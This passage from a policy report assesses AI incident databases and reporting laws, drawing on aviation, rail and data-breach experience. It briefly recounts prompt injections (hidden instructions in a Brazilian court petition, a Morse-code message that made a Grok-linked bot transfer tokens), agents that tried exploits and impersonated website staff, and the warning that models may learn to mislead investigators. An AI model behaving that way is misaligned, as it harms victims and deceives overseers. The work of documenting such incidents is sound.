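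The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software collects its entries. It listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, and was growing by roughly 30 a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. The models then classify the individual articles, and each group gets the most common label.

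This is fast and cheap, but the results need careful checking. In early December the monitor's list of hazards included a former OpenAI researcher's warning about falling asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. Its list of incidents included a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The same entry covered a real attack on Canadian government networks, which also had a separate entry. Anyone counting entries would therefore count the test as a harm and the Canadian attack twice.

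The monitor can also count an incident more than once when news of it emerges slowly. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. The news about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face came out over months, so one intrusion could easily have produced several entries.

In April 2025, MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, launched a site where companies can confidentially report malicious acts against AI systems, such as tampering with a model or feeding it hostile data, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Companies might use it to report prompt injections that would never appear in the news. But MITRE does not appear to publish a count of the reports, so outsiders can't tell whether many companies use the site.

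These collections are hard to combine because each describes incidents differently. Dixon and Frase found this problem even between the AIID and a similar volunteer project, the AIAAIC Repository, which had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. The OECD has proposed a common format in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which keeps 29 of 88 possible questions from four existing frameworks. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of those frameworks, and the other 19 were kept to fill gaps.

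Only seven of the 29 fields are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The name of the AI system and the date the incident first occurred are optional, and there is no field for the date anyone discovered it. A regulator that adopted the format unchanged could not calculate how long developers take to notice their agents' actions, which accounted for most of the delay in the case of the false police tip in Philadelphia. Perset and colleagues expect regulators to adapt the format, and a discovery date would be a sensible addition.

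### How many entries concern jailbreaks, injections or leaks?

Very few do, as far as titles reveal. Of the AIID's entries 1471 to 1592, the first 122 in Atherton's batch, none has "jailbreak" in its title and one has "prompt injection". Five seem to concern a manipulated model or leaked data:

- An internal AI agent at Meta gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who had no right to see it.
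- Someone hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, apparently to influence an AI tool called Galileu.
- Engineers allegedly processed Indian students' data with Google's Gemini in breach of the students' privacy.
- Meta's AI support bot reportedly let people take over well-known Instagram accounts.
- A user of the social network X reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens.

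Those five entries are about 4 per cent of the 122. Fifteen of the 122 concern Kosovo. Atherton sorts the whole batch into ten groups, including scams and impersonation (27 entries), political influence (25) and agents and cybersecurity (11), but has no group for jailbreaks. Titles usually describe the harm, so an entry about what someone did with a model's answer may involve a jailbreak that the title doesn't mention. Five is therefore a rough minimum.

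Journalists can report only the incidents they find out about, and some are much easier to see than others. MIT's classification of the AIID attributes around half of the reported incidents to systems that generate images, video or voices. A fake video of a prime minister is public as soon as someone posts it, and a journalist can show it to readers. If an assistant sends a customer file to a stranger, the company may be the only one to know, and it has little reason to tell a newspaper. A jailbreak that has no consequences is also unlikely to be reported, because there is no victim to complain.

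The gap between the incidents that occur and those that databases record is probably widest for agents. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, recounts a September 2026 Axios report that tens of thousands of incidents had occurred at OpenAI and other developers, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. The AIID's group for agents and cybersecurity gained 11 entries in three months. The two figures count different things over different periods, but no plausible adjustment would make them close.

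A press-based database can still show that a type of failure has happened, and it preserves accounts that would otherwise be scattered across local newspapers. It can't show whether agents are becoming safer, because that requires a failure rate, and newspapers don't report how many times agents ran.

### One event in three kinds of record

Entry 1828 in the AIID covers the October 2026 test in which Trajectory Labs' agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Neither the GDPR nor California's SB 53 is known to have required a report, since there is no sign that the agents obtained personal data and the event fell far short of a critical safety incident under SB 53. The table compares the entry and the Epoch account it links to with what the two laws would require in a report of an event that met their criteria.

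| Question | AIID entry 1828 | GDPR notice | SB 53 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Attempted exploits and impersonation, with a link to Epoch's account | Nature of the breach | Short description in plain language |
| Who ran the agents? | Trajectory Labs | No required field; the notice comes from whoever controls the data | No required field; the report comes from the model's developer |
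| Which model was it? | Not named | No required field | No required field |
| Who was affected? | Epoch and its staff | Approximate numbers of people and records | No required field |
| How serious was it? | Left to the reader | Likely consequences for people | Reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident |
| What has been done about it? | Epoch and Trajectory chose what to publish | Measures taken or proposed | No required field |
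| Who can read it? | Anyone | The data protection authority | State officials; exempt from public-records requests |

A website owner could learn more from the public entry than from either official form. It names the testing company and leads to an account of what the agents tried, so the owner could check for similar attempts. But Epoch left out the models and their developers because it had not verified which ones were involved. A report to California would identify the developer, because the developer has to file it. A GDPR notice would be the most useful of the three for deciding whether anyone needs to change a password.

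Public databases also draw on disclosures required by law. AIID entry 1823 concerns radiology researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York who reportedly used patients' data in AI tools without authorisation. Its source is the institution's notice to patients, which probably exists because US health-privacy law requires such notices after many breaches. If California's reports were made public after a delay, with dangerous details removed, the AIID could collect those too.

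### What nine older industries learned

Other fields have decades of experience with incident reporting. Wei and Heim reviewed the literature and compared the design of established reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. This method can identify common practices and explain some failures, but it can't measure how many accidents a system prevented. Wei and Heim also say they did not weigh costs against benefits.

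The comparison of reporting systems covers seven dimensions: the goal (learning or accountability), who files and receives reports, the type of incident, how far risk has turned into harm, whether the law requires reports, whether the reporter stays anonymous, and what the recipient does next. The goal influences most of the others. For example, a regulator needs to know who was responsible in order to punish negligence, but engineers can often learn from a mistake without knowing who made it.

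The main argument for collecting reports of near misses is that they far outnumber harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI failures are distributed similarly, a law that requires reports only after deaths will miss nearly all the evidence. Most older near-miss systems are voluntary, though, and writers on the subject agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

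Mandatory reporting duties in these industries generally cover only serious harm. They can be a good source of information. By one estimate, manufacturers acting under a legal duty submit 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Vague reporting thresholds cause problems. When US rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified.

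A lawyer for an AI company could do much the same with the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk". Wei and Heim don't settle how to define an AI incident, but like Arnold and Llerena, they suggest a short early report of severe incidents and a later report of the findings.

### Why aviation's system worked and rail's did not

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the industry send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes the reporters' names. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, can't use the reports to punish people, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s and has revealed hazards that no other source had shown.

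The US rail regulator copied the design of the aviation reporting system, and NASA runs the rail system too. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted recipient were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part. The aviation regulator had involved its industry early, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with the trade unions.

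Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would behave like airlines. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their employees have almost no unions. AI also causes problems in many industries, whereas pilots and air traffic controllers work in the same one. A close relationship between a regulator and a few powerful developers could also lead the regulator to serve the developers.

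Aviation's voluntary reporting system gives only limited support to the case for voluntary sharing. It supplements a mandatory system, since the law requires airlines to report certain accidents and collisions. It also takes reports from individuals, while the Frontier Model Forum exchanges information between companies. An engineer who has seen an agent escape may be willing to report it even if the company's lawyers are not. The aviation system's two million reports show that people use it, but not how much it has improved safety, because flying has become safer for many reasons, including better aircraft.

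The older systems also show why lawmakers might separate the study of incidents from enforcement. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. Companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records, which would make even compulsory reports less informative. One solution is to give the two jobs to different bodies. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but has no power to regulate, and companies cooperate partly because participants get access to the investigators' findings.

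### More reporters and more kinds of AI

Under Dixon and Frase's proposal for CSET, organisations would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report what they had seen. A central body would set minimum requirements that other agencies could adapt, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. They base the proposal partly on healthcare, where reliance on voluntary reports left incidents out and produced data that could not be compared.

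The public would probably send more reports through a link inside the chatbot than through a state website. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and 10 per cent told a government agency. The law would need to require the company to pass serious reports on to the government.

Matias and Zhang would extend reporting duties to more kinds of AI. New York's RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, but they prefer to judge risk by how independently a system acts, where an organisation uses it and which tools it can operate. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling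 a computer. A threshold based on training would not cover a cheap agent, even one that could do damage because it had access to a company's bank account.

Matias and Zhang would also have organisations report all along the supply chain. This would bring in many small firms, and a form that takes a frontier developer's compliance team an afternoon might take a dentist's office a week. Matias and Zhang accept that the burden of reporting affects whether people do it, and want public infrastructure to reduce it. They also warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. More reports wouldn't solve that problem if the evidence in them came from the model itself.

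Governments risk creating too many reporting systems. Wei and Heim point to US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Reporting is simpler for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies. People report them all to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which forwards each report to whichever agency needs it.

### What breach-notification laws achieved

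Research on data breaches comes closest to measuring whether a reporting duty protects anyone. The best-known study is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, which Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti published in 2011. They used the Federal Trade Commission's state-by-state figures on identity theft from 2002 to 2009. States adopted disclosure laws in different years, so they could compare the change in identity theft in states that had just adopted one with the change elsewhere over the same period. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

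A reduction of this size is worthwhile but modest. It is also uncertain, because the figures come from people who complained, and victims often don't know how a thief got their details. The laws may themselves have prompted some complaints, since someone who receives a breach notice may check a bank statement, find a fraud and report it. The figures would then understate the benefit. Other changes in the states that adopted laws early could have biased the estimate in either direction.

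Wei and Heim cite two later results from Kesari (2023). Requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies relied on the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

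These percentages suggest that the results of a reporting duty depend on who receives the reports and exactly how the duty is worded. They measure different outcomes, so they don't show that one rule works twice as well as another. Companies applied the exemption for encrypted data, which had looked reasonable, to cases where the encryption protected nobody. The EU's exemption for AI research before release could have the same weakness if it covers an agent that has already entered another company's server.

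### How far this carries over to AI

The results apply best to the email case and the pasted client records, which are data breaches that happen to involve AI. This supports the view that existing law is enough, but only for leaks of personal data.

The findings on breach notification carry over less well to the jailbreak and the intruding agent. A breach notice works partly by telling victims what to do, while a report under SB 53 goes to officials and stays confidential, so it could help only through deterrence or through officials warning others. Kesari's result on attorneys general makes deterrence plausible. But identity theft was common and similar across states, while AI incidents can be as different as a false tip to the police and an attack on a hospital.

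A real effect would also be hard to detect with so few incidents. If a reporting law cut AI incidents by 10 per cent, a researcher comparing two equal periods would need about 1,500 incidents in the first to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, assuming incidents occur independently. For a reduction of 6.1 per cent, the researcher would need about 4,100. The AIID's 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity in three months are far too few. The tens of thousands of incidents in developers' own records might be enough if outside researchers could study them.

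The evidence moderately favours a separate duty to report AI incidents, alongside a protected voluntary channel. Press-based databases miss most of what developers see, rail companies largely ignored a confidential scheme when they were free to do so, and laws that made companies report breaches appear to have reduced harm. There is much less support for requiring a report of every near miss, since the older industries mostly collect those reports voluntarily. The evidence also doesn't show that voluntary exchange between companies fails, since the Frontier Model Forum has published no figures on its own exchange.

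State laws on frontier AI won't allow a comparison like the one Romanosky and colleagues made, because the same few developers operate in every state and no similar companies fall outside the laws. Researchers would need better company records of how many tasks agents ran, when each incident happened and was noticed, and whether the same failure happened again elsewhere after a warning. They would also need an independent check of a sample of logs to estimate how many incidents go unreported. In aviation, an estimate of this kind suggests that the regulator's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

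A regulator could also run an experiment on prompt injection, which affects many companies. It would send every company that uses a vulnerable assistant the same urgent warning, and give half of them, chosen at random, a detailed account of how the attack worked and which defenses failed. If those companies suffered fewer repeat attacks than the others over the next six months, that would be direct evidence that detailed reports prevent harm.
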